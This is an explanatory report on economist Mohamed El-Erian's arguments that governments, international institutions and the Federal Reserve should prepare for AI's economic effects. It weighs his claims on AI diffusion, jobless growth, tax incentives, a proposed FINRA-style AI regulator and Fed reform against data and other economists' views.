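# Mohamed El-Erian's calls for governments and central banks to prepare for AI

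## Who is Mohamed El-Erian, and where does he say policy lags on AI?

Mohamed El-Erian (born 1958) is an Egyptian-American economist who writes for a general audience about markets, central banks and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. He expects AI to make economies much more productive, but argues that governments and central banks, above all the US Federal Reserve, have not prepared for it, and that this could waste much of the gain and worsen inequality.

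El-Erian spent about fifteen years at the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, and rose to deputy director. He moved into finance in 1998 and was chief executive of PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, from 2007 to 2014. He is now chief economic adviser at Allianz, the German insurer that owns PIMCO, and chair of Gramercy Funds Management, which invests in emerging markets (Ma, 2026, *Financial markets are losing the security blanket*). He has also chaired Microsoft's investment advisory committee. He therefore comments on interest rates and AI spending while advising or chairing firms whose investments gain or lose with both. He teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and was president of Queens' College, Cambridge, from 2020 until September 2025. He wrote the 2023 book *Permacrisis*, on repairing growth and international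 cooperation, with former British prime minister Gordon Brown, Nobel laureate Michael Spence and Reid Lidow.

### Working on AI and working with it

Productivity means output per hour worked. If a clinic that saw 20 patients a day now sees 24 with the same staff and hours, its productivity has risen by 20%. Most technologies raise productivity in one trade or another, but a general-purpose technology raises it across most of the economy. *Will AI Improve Welfare for All (2026)* gives the usual examples of electricity, the combustion engine and the internet. The essay also says that the technical capabilities of these inventions did not bring the gains by themselves, and much of El-Erian's case rests on this point. Factory owners got little out of electric motors until they rearranged the factory floor around them.

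El-Erian puts AI in this class and thinks it may go further. In a September 2026 column, he cited the view of James Manyika, a senior Google executive, that AI is also becoming an "invention machine for inventions", a tool that speeds up the discovery of other tools.

In November 2025, El-Erian argued that it is not enough to focus on working *on* AI, which means building better models. People and firms must also learn to use the models well, which he called working *with* AI. Jain (2025), in *El-Erian Warns Failure To Work 'With' AI Risks Fueling Political, Social Opposition*, reported that he found the advances in the models "breathtaking" but warned that failing to work with AI would feed political opposition and bring out the features of AI that widen inequality. A week later, at an investment conference, he said too many companies treat AI as a "cost minimizer", a means of labour displacement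 (doing work in place of people), when the larger gain is in labour enhancement (making the people they have more productive). Lichtenberg (2025), in *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian warns the AI bubble will ‘end in tears’*, covered that talk, in which El-Erian also called the investment boom a "rational bubble".

Managers who have tried to bring AI into a business tend to agree with Neil Ashe, head of the lighting company Acuity, that the hard part is changing the company. "The technology is not the hard part," Ashe said at a Stanford forum that month where El-Erian also spoke, according to *Cutting through the AI noise*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's account of the forum.

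### Does the United States lack a diffusion policy?

At the conference, El-Erian said that the United States has no comprehensive policy for the spread of AI into everyday work, which economists call diffusion, while China and the United Arab Emirates do. The word "comprehensive" may not be his, since it comes from Lichtenberg's paraphrase in an article that Fortune first drafted with generative AI, but the claim would be wrong without it.

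In July 2025, four months before he spoke, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. It identifies slow adoption, particularly in large established organisations, as a bottleneck and recommends ways to speed it up. Regulators would set up "sandboxes" where firms can try AI tools under supervision. Federal standards bodies would bring together companies and researchers in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to agree on standards and measure AI's effect on productivity. The Treasury would clarify when employers can pay for AI training tax-free, and federal employees whose work could benefit from advanced language models would get access to them. These are recommendations to agencies, and the plan sets no target for adoption across the economy.

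China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, calls for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, across six areas that include industry, consumption and public services. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and its national strategy through 2031 commits the government to using AI in public services and in priority sectors such as energy, logistics, tourism and healthcare.

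El-Erian is right about ambition and coordination, but wrong if he means that Washington has ignored AI. The more ambitious plans may not work better, because a ministry can meet a penetration target, which counts devices and agents in use, without anyone producing more per hour.

In January, El-Erian (2026) went further, writing that China and some Middle Eastern countries are pulling ahead of the West in putting AI to use, and that this gap will decide who leads the next phase of productivity growth. He gave no figures, and the best data on the question come from Google. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) found that AI use per person closely tracks national wealth, with 1% higher GDP per person associated with about 0.9% more use. Several middle-income countries in Latin America and the Middle East are exceptions, using AI at rates comparable to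 Western Europe's. That fits his claim about the Middle East reasonably well, but the data provide almost no evidence about China, where Google does not offer its Gemini models.

### Broad but shallow

By September 2026 El-Erian was describing the problem more precisely. Citing a "particularly insightful and comprehensive study from Google", he wrote that AI had spread very broadly but rather shallowly through the US economy. It had not got deep into workflows, so much of its potential to raise productivity remained untapped. He did not name the study, but his summary matches the ATLAS paper's almost word for word.

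Iscenko and colleagues studied 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI from 6 to 19 April 2026, drawn from the Gemini app, the AI mode of Google's search engine, and the unpaid tier of Google's interface for software developers. Software removed personal details, sorted the interactions into work and non-work, summarised them and grouped similar ones. It then matched the work-related groups to the US government's lists of occupations and their tasks.

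The researchers found that AI use was broad but shallow. They saw it in 68% of occupations, which account for just over 88% of US employment. This means that most people are in a line of work where somebody uses AI, not that 88% of workers use it. In the median occupation with any AI use, AI was used in 21% of tasks, and only 3% of occupations had AI use in more than three-quarters of their tasks. People mostly wanted help with drafting, checking or looking things up. In non-routine mental work, people tried to hand over a whole task in less than 10% of conversations.

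The study's data exclude paid use of the developer interface, including what large companies run through Google Cloud, as well as Google's office software and its coding agent. This bears directly on El-Erian's point, because those are where one would expect to find AI built into a workflow. The study therefore probably understates the depth of AI use, though nobody outside Google can say by how much. It also records what people asked for but not whether AI saved them any time. Manyika, whose views El-Erian quotes with approval in the same column, co-wrote the study.

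Surveys that do not depend on Google's logs support "shallow" more than "broad". *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a Census Bureau survey of businesses from November 2025 to January 2026, in which 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function. Of those firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. Workers report more use than their employers do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of that gap is presumably people using chatbots on their own initiative. If so, it fits what El-Erian means, since employees can use chatbots before their company has reorganised around them.

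### Three futures, and growth without jobs

In a December 2025 column, El-Erian gave his central scenario for the US economy in 2026 a probability of no more than 50%, and split the rest about equally between a much better outcome and a much worse one.

The central case was decent growth driven by AI investment, with inflation stuck above the Fed's target and a stagnant labour market. In the good case, firms would adopt AI and robotics faster than expected, and the economy's capacity would grow quickly enough to meet demand, producing a boom without inflation. In the bad case, a burst of instability would most likely begin in the bond market, where governments with large deficits and AI companies compete for the same lenders, and policy mistakes or geopolitical conflict would make it worse.

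The three scenarios are broad enough to cover most years, and it is hard to say which one happened. Growth, weak hiring and sticky inflation fit the central case. But that case included interest rate cuts by the Fed, and in *The Weekly Look at the Global Economy and Markets* of 28 November 2026 El-Erian reported that investors were nearly certain of a rise in December. He had also reported that labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, which fits the good case. The violent swings he reported in technology shares fit the bad case.

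In his central case, El-Erian returns most often to decoupling, his word for economic growth without matching growth in jobs. At Stanford, according to SIEPR, he worried about an economy in which AI replaces workers and employment declines while GDP rises. By January he was writing that the decoupling was already visible, in a column that cited growth of 4.3% for the third quarter of 2025. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows that growth fell to 0.2% in the next quarter, so the third-quarter figure alone is weak evidence of decoupling.

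Output grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), but employers barely hired over roughly the same period. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, after an average gain of 67,000 a month over the previous twelve months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). El-Erian had said October's strong jobs report confirmed that the labour market's momentum was intact, but the bureau has since cut its figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* that David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimates two years of 2.3% growth should have produced about 155,000 jobs a month.

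The decoupling is real, but the evidence for the cause that worries El-Erian is much weaker. Growth in output is roughly growth in hours worked plus growth in productivity, so when output rises and hours hardly move, productivity must rise, whatever the reason hours are flat. Employers may want fewer people because AI does the work, or there may be few people to hire.

Most of the 2026 data favour the second explanation. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen, but it fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November. The labour force shrank by about a million over the same period, which Kelly blames mainly on the reversal of immigration policy. The Federal Reserve economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos, whom Lichtenberg also cites, think the labour force may have stopped growing, in which case the economy needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment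 steady. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, sees no significant effect of AI on the US labour market.

The question remains open for two reasons. Employers who are short of workers normally raise pay, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, pointed out that hourly wages rose by 3.0% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. National averages can also hide harm to one group. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds signs that the effects are falling disproportionately on the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. El-Erian was describing what might happen "over time", and Goldman Sachs also expects AI layoffs to come later, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave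 never arrived in 2026*, but the jobless growth of 2026 is not good evidence that the process has begun.

### Costs now, benefits later

In a September 2026 column, El-Erian also wrote that AI could eventually ease low growth, high debt, climate change and inequality, but that building and deploying it may make the same problems worse first. He called this timing problem an "intertemporal mismatch".

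His main example is credit. Governments running deficits and ordinary companies already borrow much of the money that bond investors have to lend. The largest cloud-computing firms now want a lot of it too, for data centres, while some reliable foreign buyers of US securities, including Japan, the Gulf states and China, have become less keen. With more borrowers and fewer lenders, interest rates rise for everybody, including people taking out mortgages. His other example is electricity. The extra demand has pushed up prices in some parts of the country, which affects poorer households most.

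The mechanism is standard economics, but El-Erian does not say how large the effect is, only that AI borrowing "has been a factor". In *The Weekly Look at the Global Economy and Markets* of 14 November, he named a disappointing inflation report as the main trigger for the mid-November rise in the ten-year US government bond yield to 5.14% and the thirty-year mortgage rate to 7.50%. AI borrowing could also be pushing rates up gradually, but he has not tried to separate the two effects.

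These near-term costs concern him more than the possibility that AI could one day cause human extinction, which he calls "obviously important" but then leaves aside. Part of his reason is political. People who are paying more for power and mortgages but have yet to benefit from AI may turn against it and slow its adoption, which would delay the benefits further. Investors saw signs of such a backlash in November 2026, when the Democrats won control of Congress and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had its worst day since March 2020. In that week's issue of his newsletter, *The Weekly Look at the Global Economy and Markets*, El-Erian (2026) described the American approach to AI development up to then as "let it rip" and wrote that the election had raised doubts about how long it would last.

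## What does he ask governments and international bodies to do?

El-Erian made most of his requests in a spring 2026 column, *Mohamed El-Erian argues that in a world of frequent and violent shocks*. He argues that governments have lost three ideas that used to guide policy. The first is that trade between countries makes conflict less likely. The second is the "Washington Consensus", the belief that free markets, careful budgets and independent central banks bring prosperity. The third is a set of long-standing assumptions about how businesses and labour markets work, which AI is now upsetting.

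He proposes a "five-part consensus" in their place. Governments would secure critical supply chains without starting trade wars, seek growth through productivity and infrastructure instead of stimulus, repair safety nets, steer AI, and reform the main international institutions.

He writes that AI's path "cannot be left to the invisible hand of the market" and that policy must "tilt the scales" towards enhancing labour and away from displacing it. He then lists five measures in one paragraph, without giving tax rates, budgets or responsible agencies. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by three MIT economists, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), comes closest to a detailed version, proposing nine policies to achieve much the same outcome.

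### Taxing workers and software

El-Erian proposes that governments use "tax systems to adjust incentives". Acemoglu and colleagues explain why the incentives might need adjusting. They write that the US tax code puts a much heavier burden on firms that hire people than on firms that invest in algorithms to automate the work. They would tax an extra dollar spent on hiring or training the same as an extra dollar spent on equipment or software.

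The table is an illustration with invented numbers. A firm can give a job to a worker or to software, and each costs $60,000 a year before tax. The worker does the job slightly better.

| | Worker | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work to the firm | $66,000 | $63,000 |
| Cost before tax | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Tax at 10% on wages and 2% on software | $6,000 | $1,200 |
| **Profit with unequal taxes** | **$0** | **$1,800** |
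| Tax at 6% on both | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| **Profit with equal taxes** | **$2,400** | **–$600** |

With unequal taxes, the firm buys the software, although the worker would have produced $3,000 more for the same pre-tax cost. Equal taxes reverse the decision. In a case like this, the reform both protects a job and raises output, as El-Erian wants.

"Tilt the scales" could also mean going further and taxing software more heavily than labour. Some firms would then keep workers in jobs that software does better or, before tax, more cheaply, and the economy would lose some of the productivity he is counting on. He does not say which he means.

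### Can officials tell enhancement from displacement?

Under equal taxation, officials don't need to judge what a piece of software is for, but the tax raises the price of software that helps a nurse as much as the price of software that replaces one. A tax break only for labour enhancement would avoid that problem, but officials would have to recognise enhancement, and there are good reasons to doubt that they could.

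One reason is that the same tool can enhance workers or displace them. Suppose a clinic's staff use AI to see 24 patients a day instead of 20. If more patients come, everyone keeps their job. If demand stays at 20, the clinic can manage with a sixth fewer staff hours, and the tool has displaced someone. A tax inspector cannot tell from the software which will happen, because that depends on demand. Michael Spence, El-Erian's co-author on *Permacrisis*, made the general point in a talk with El-Erian and James Manyika of Google. According to *How could AI impact the global economy?*, a blog's account of the talk, Spence said that the long-run effect on work depends on "elasticities of demand", meaning how much more people buy as prices fall.

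The other reason is that enhancement does not always help the worker. Acemoglu and colleagues sort new technologies into five categories and count only one, technology that creates new tasks for people, as unambiguously good for workers. They imagine an AI system that guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through aircraft maintenance, which would make an untrained person far more capable but a certified mechanic's training worth much less.

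Something similar has happened to taxi drivers. According to the paper, the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, as technology made the trade easier to enter, while their average income fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. It is hard to say which side of El-Erian's scales this belongs on.

The three economists concede that targeting work in which AI complements people is "challenging" in the abstract. They propose choosing sectors instead of technologies, starting where the opportunities are plentiful and the government already pays many of the bills. This seems right for those sectors, but it offers little help with banks, law firms or call centres, where the government is not the main customer.

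Their case that the market needs correcting is also weaker than their explanation of how it might go wrong. They argue that managers may automate to weaken unions, or to keep profits that skilled employees would otherwise share, even when this lowers productivity. But they call their view that firms underinvest in pro-worker AI an "informal assessment" and say no authoritative estimates exist.

### Early wins in health and education

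They choose health care and education, the same two sectors El-Erian names. He calls for "early-win investments" there because AI "can bridge service-delivery gaps", presumably by doing some of the work of a doctor or tutor for people who have too little access to one.

Governments have influence in both health care and education. Acemoglu and colleagues note that US public insurance programmes paid 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and that public money covers 92% of spending on schools. They suggest that governments could buy AI tools designed to support teachers, or change what public insurers pay when a nurse practitioner treats patients with the help of AI. A 2009 law set a precedent by using payments and penalties to push hospitals towards electronic health records. About 10% of hospitals had them at the time, and nearly all did within a decade.

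That precedent shows that governments can get a technology adopted, but whether adoption produces a win depends heavily on design. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which some pairings of people and AI did better than either alone, while others did worse than the people or the AI alone. They want federal research grants to help work out which designs support sound decisions and learning. If that research is still needed, a government that buys AI tools for its schools and clinics now cannot count on a quick win.

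El-Erian himself says little about education. In the column, he gives it as one of two examples of a social sector but does not say what schools or universities should teach or how they should examine students who use AI. According to the blog's account of his talk with Spence and Manyika, he used the word "leapfrog", apparently to mean that AI could let poorer people skip stages of development. Jain reported that in November 2025 he also urged individuals to get better at interacting with AI, but he did not say who should teach them.

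### Guidance, training and support

El-Erian also calls on governments to give companies guidance that favours restructuring for jobs and productivity over "immediate cost savings". He wants them to "retool" public-private partnerships so that workers' skills keep up, and to offer transition support to the most vulnerable.

The guidance is probably the weakest of the three. If a firm automates to save money, advice from a ministry is unlikely to stop it. Guidance could help firms that want to use AI well but do not know how, and El-Erian thinks there are many. In a January 2026 essay, *The Global Economy Must Adapt to Avoid Tumult This Year*, he asked for "coherent A.I. adoption policies" that raise output while limiting shocks to the labour market, with leading companies helping to design and implement them. He does not discuss what happens when those companies make more money by displacing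 workers.

Training has wide political support but a mixed reputation. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a framework for responding to AI's effects on work, gives "let's train everyone for the jobs of the future" as an example of the silver bullets governments turn to. It is more positive about apprenticeships, which both Democratic and Republican states are expanding, and about the "right to retraining" that has emerged in state policy.

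The framework sorts policies into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence employers and workers, "buffers" such as unemployment insurance, and "shifts" in the role of paid work or in who owns the wealth that AI creates. Nearly all of El-Erian's proposals are steers or buffers. He does not ask governments to slow automation, shorten the working week or give the public a share in AI companies. He also complains in the column that some safety nets discourage people from working and turn them into "wards of the state", so he would presumably want transition support to lead back to a job.

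He does not say who counts as vulnerable. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study of AI's effects on employment, had been revised with more data. The revised study found no widespread displacement, but the AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%.

This favours help for particular groups over a programme for the whole workforce. But governments usually design transition support for people who have lost a job. If the gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners, many of those affected were never hired, and unemployment insurance based on past earnings would do little for them. Subsidised apprenticeships or first jobs would fit better, though El-Erian mentions neither.

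### How close is he to other economists?

His general position had become close to mainstream by the summer. In July, Erik Brynjolfsson and three other economists organised a short public statement. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it, more than 200 people had signed, including sixteen Nobel laureates, among them Spence and Acemoglu. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) listed signatories from the political left, such as Paul Krugman, and from the right, such as Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen.

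The signatories call for policies and institutions that make AI complement human abilities, which El-Erian calls labour enhancement. They also want more research into AI's economic effects. In September, El-Erian complained that the group of economists and behavioural scientists studying AI is "still too small".

El-Erian and the statement differ mainly in emphasis. The statement starts from the possibility that AI becomes "radically more powerful" within ten years and transforms the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. El-Erian worries more about harms already arriving. He is also more specific, since he at least names taxes, health and education. The statement had to leave out most of what Krugman and Cowen would disagree about, especially tax, so that both could sign it.

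### Common standards and a FINRA for AI

According to Jain, El-Erian said in November 2025 that governments should agree on basic standards and regulations for AI. He did not say what the standards should cover. He was also worried about bad actors turning AI into a weapon, but he urged the leading AI companies, rather than governments, to do more to combat this.

By September 2026, El-Erian had written in *Mohamed El-Erian finds that while diffusion of AI has been very broad* that policymakers would need "agile public-private partnerships". His example was a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

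In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes how an AI version would work. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier". Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The industry would provide most of the money, because testing needs expensive computing power and people whom AI companies also want to hire.

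The main objection is capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Critics can point to FINRA's own record. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, considers its fines so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, thought at least 13 deserved the label.

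In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, policy specialists Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They doubt that FINRA's safeguard, a board with more public members than industry members, is enough. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep all industry money away from the people who decide what "safe" means. Companies would also have to commit to both funding and model access in one multi-year agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

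Others have broader doubts about self-regulation. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but only under public oversight, and warns against rules that lock in a few incumbents. Hassabis answers part of this criticism by exempting models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities. Kahn quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sees the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wants independent audits and a clear timetable for making the scheme mandatory.

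El-Erian does not discuss regulatory capture, which is surprising in someone who has spent so long around financial regulation. The omission matters more because his sources are close to the industry. The proposal comes from the head of a Google company, and in October El-Erian published an essay, *AI Is a Choice* (2026), with the economist Alex Imas and Google's Manyika.

The body would also do little about most of El-Erian's concerns. It could help keep dangerous tools from bad actors, but it would not examine whether firms use AI to enhance labour or displace it. Nguyen and colleagues think the public would distrust an organisation that tests for the risks that companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

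The US government took an interest in the idea, but its progress then seemed to slow. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Before the text was released that day, Gold and Talcott (2026) wrote in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pact.

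### Reforming the UN, IMF and World Bank

An American body could not set common global standards alone. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Europe and Asia to resist one that US companies pay for, and suggest giving allied governments seats from the start. Although El-Erian is a former IMF official, he does not give the job of setting these standards to an international institution.

The fifth part of his consensus is that the United Nations, the IMF and the World Bank must change to survive. He says their structures and governance are outdated, and wants a "more representative and responsive" system. At the IMF, for example, voting power largely follows each country's financial contribution, and the United States has enough votes to block major decisions alone. El-Erian does not say which votes, seats or rules he would change, and he gives none of the three institutions a task specific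 to AI. His general argument for reform, that the world faces more frequent shocks, does not depend on AI.

The IMF, meanwhile, is already studying AI's economic risks. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, its managing director, Georgieva (2026), cites the fund's estimates that AI could affect about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies, although she sees no apparent impact on the job market so far. She also describes a financial risk that no national regulator can monitor alone. The largest cloud-computing companies invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from those same companies, and borrowed money often funds part of these deals. Investors in many countries own the shares and bonds, so losses could spread around the world if one large AI developer disappointed the market.

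## What does he want the Federal Reserve to change?

Congress has given the Federal Reserve two goals, stable prices and maximum employment. The Fed defines stable prices as inflation of 2% a year and pursues both goals mainly by raising or lowering short-term interest rates. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which slows inflation but also hiring. To choose a rate, officials need an estimate of potential output, the most the economy can produce without pushing inflation up.

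That estimate depends on productivity. Suppose that hours worked grow by 0.5% a year and the Fed expects productivity to grow by 1.5%. It will worry about inflation whenever the economy grows by much more than 2%. If AI has raised productivity growth to 2.5%, the economy can safely grow by 3%, and a Fed that holds it to 2% sacrifices output and jobs. If the Fed counts on gains from AI that never arrive, the result is higher inflation. Rate changes can take a year or more to have their full effect, so officials have to judge future productivity as well as current productivity.

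### Data dependence

El-Erian criticizes the Fed's data dependence, its habit of setting rates by the latest published figures rather than by a view of where the economy is heading. The figures describe the past, and rate changes take time to work, so a Fed that waits for proof will act late. He has argued that Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed from 2018 until May 2026, was more backward-looking than earlier chairs. The best-known contrast is Alan Greenspan, who in the 1990s acted on a view of productivity that official figures did not yet support.

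El-Erian also thinks the habit makes markets volatile. Pringle (2025) reported in *‘This Fed went to sleep,’ says top economist Mohamed El-Erian* that traders had raised the odds of a December 2025 rate cut from even to more than 87%. "It's crazy," El-Erian said. If investors know that the Fed will follow the next figure, they have good reason to change their minds whenever one comes out.

Data dependence has a reasonable defence. Powell's term included a pandemic and large changes in tariffs, and an official who distrusts the forecasts has reason to wait for evidence. El-Erian's leading example also weakens his case. In a June 2026 Yahoo Finance interview, *Mohamed El-Erian's Fed warning*, he said the Fed made a "big mistake" in 2021 by calling inflation transitory. But "transitory" was a forecast, and officials stuck to it for months while the figures got worse. If they had followed the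 data more closely, they would probably have raised rates sooner.

### The 2020 and 2025 frameworks

The Fed's framework is its public statement of how it will pursue its two goals. Officials rewrote it in 2020, after a decade of inflation mostly below 2%. They said they would make up for this by letting inflation run moderately above 2% for a time, and that they would respond to shortfalls in employment but not to high employment alone. Inflation rose sharply the next year. El-Erian told Yahoo Finance that the framework was "dead on arrival because it was so backward-looking", and officials do seem to have designed it for the previous decade's problem.

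Powell presented a revised framework in August 2025 at Jackson Hole, the annual central banking conference in Wyoming. It dropped the plan to make up for low inflation. El-Erian says the Fed "never completed" this framework, but he did not explain in the interview what was missing. He had criticized Powell's speech for naming structural changes in the economy without saying what they meant for policy, and he presumably means the same thing here.

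Powell's answer, in the same speech, was that monetary policy can steady the business cycle but can do little to alter structural change. That is true, but the Fed still has to consider how many immigrants arrive and how fast companies adopt AI when it sets rates, because both affect potential output.

### How much of this is about AI?

Very little of his case for reform depends on AI. The inflation mistake of 2021 came before ChatGPT. In the June interview, he also criticised the Fed for lax compliance by senior officials and for letting its balance sheet (the bonds and other assets it owns) grow from $2 trillion to $9 trillion and then shrink to $6 trillion without a theory of how large it should be. AI came up later, in connection with investment and public opinion.

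In December 2025, El-Erian asked the Fed to use scenario analysis instead of point estimates and to look more closely at the supply side of the economy. Pringle's account of those remarks does not mention AI either. El-Erian would presumably still want nearly all of these reforms if AI proved disappointing.

Still, AI makes the reforms more urgent because it might change potential output quickly. To apply them to AI, the Fed would use more current data, consider several scenarios instead of one central forecast, and state its view of productivity explicitly.

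El-Erian asks whether the data the Fed already uses are current or stale. He is not asking for "a whole host of inflation numbers". To track AI, the Fed could follow business surveys and AI companies' sales as well as GDP, and it already does some of this. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and the Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, cited reports that the two leading AI labs sell more than $100 billion of tokens a year, over six times as much as a year earlier. Such sales figures arrive quickly because they measure spending, but they do not show whether customers produced more per hour.

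His criticism about scenarios is partly unfair. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, point out that central banks have regularly used scenarios since the mid-1990s. Since 2010, every Tealbook, the briefing that Fed staff prepare before each rate decision, has included a chapter on risks. The public sees a Tealbook only about five years later, so his complaint makes more sense if it is about what the Fed tells people and how much the scenarios influence its decisions.

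Another weakness, according to Adrian and colleagues, is that scenarios usually come without probabilities. They propose weighting the scenarios so that together they match a statistical forecast of how likely different outcomes are. El-Erian did attach probabilities to his own three scenarios for 2026, but he does not always avoid point estimates. In June he said his "strong expectation" was that the Fed would do nothing for the rest of the year, but by mid-November many of its officials were signalling support for additional rate rises.

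A speech published by the Philadelphia Fed (2026), one of the Fed's twelve regional banks, shows what an explicit view of productivity might look like. In its low scenario, the gains are temporary and productivity growth returns to the 1% to 1.5% a year of the 2010s. In the medium scenario, growth surges for three to five years and then settles at about 2.25%. In the high scenario, AI raises growth above its historical trend over the long term.

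The differences compound. At 1.25% a year, output per hour rises by 13% in a decade, and at 2.25% it rises by 25%. But the first year or two could look much the same in all three scenarios.

### What has the Fed done under Warsh?

Warsh announced five task forces on 17 June 2026, after his first meeting as chairman. According to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026), they cover communications, the balance sheet, data sources, productivity and jobs, and inflation frameworks. These topics are close to El-Erian's own list, and nine days later he said that the five areas "really do need work" and mattered more than the next rate decision. He then discussed markets, data, the framework and the balance sheet, but not productivity and jobs, the subject of the task force that deals with AI.

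The three leaders of the Fed's task force all have ties to the AI industry. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists them as Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive, and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. They know the technology well, but the Fed also needs people with no stake in AI to check the more optimistic claims. At the task force's conference in November, Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic impact (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*).

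On 28 August, in his first Jackson Hole speech as chairman, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) called AI "potentially a new factor of production", meaning a basic input such as labour or capital. If it is one, estimates of potential output based only on workers, machines and buildings could be badly wrong. Warsh did not say that they were, but he asked whether AI would bring a large and lasting rise in productivity, when, and whether it would complement workers or compete with them.

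Much of Warsh's speech resembles El-Erian's own arguments. Warsh warned against setting "forward-looking policy based on stale or inaccurate data" and against relying on isolated figures. He also described a "hall-of-mirrors problem", in which investors watch the Fed for guidance while the Fed watches market prices, so both can miss what is happening in the economy. El-Erian calls much the same problem an "unhealthy interdependency".

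But Warsh also said that the task forces' recommendations would come later and have "no bearing" on current decisions. He also wants the Fed to say less. He opposes regular forward guidance (advance signals about future rates) and doubts that publishing forecasts to show how the Fed would react works well in practice. Saying less might make markets less fixated on the Fed's statements, but it is hard to reconcile with an explicit view of productivity, because outsiders can't tell whether the Fed has stopped being backward-looking if it doesn't share its view.

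### The three staff scenarios

At the conference in San Francisco on 16 November, Warsh said the Board's staff had begun using models to generate scenarios for AI. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". He added that many other outcomes were possible, "probably including one that will prove most accurate".

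In the best scenario, AI raises productivity, and workers and owners of capital share the gains. Economic growth stays above its long-run average, and the country remains close to full employment.

In another scenario, growth is just as fast, but companies automate work faster than displaced people can retrain and find other jobs. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes Warsh as saying that some jobs are "displaced, rather than complemented, by technology". Unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment. This scenario is close to what El-Erian calls decoupling.

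In the remaining scenario, AI disappoints investors. According to the Korea Daily's *AI economic impact* (2026), share prices fall as people realise that data centres and chips will earn less than hoped, companies cut investment, and households that have lost money on shares spend less. Growth slows, and Warsh expects a "more notable rise in unemployment" than in the automation scenario. Financial firms are already worried about something like this. In a New York Fed survey of 23 people from banks, securities firms and investment funds that autumn, about 90% cited AI-related risks.

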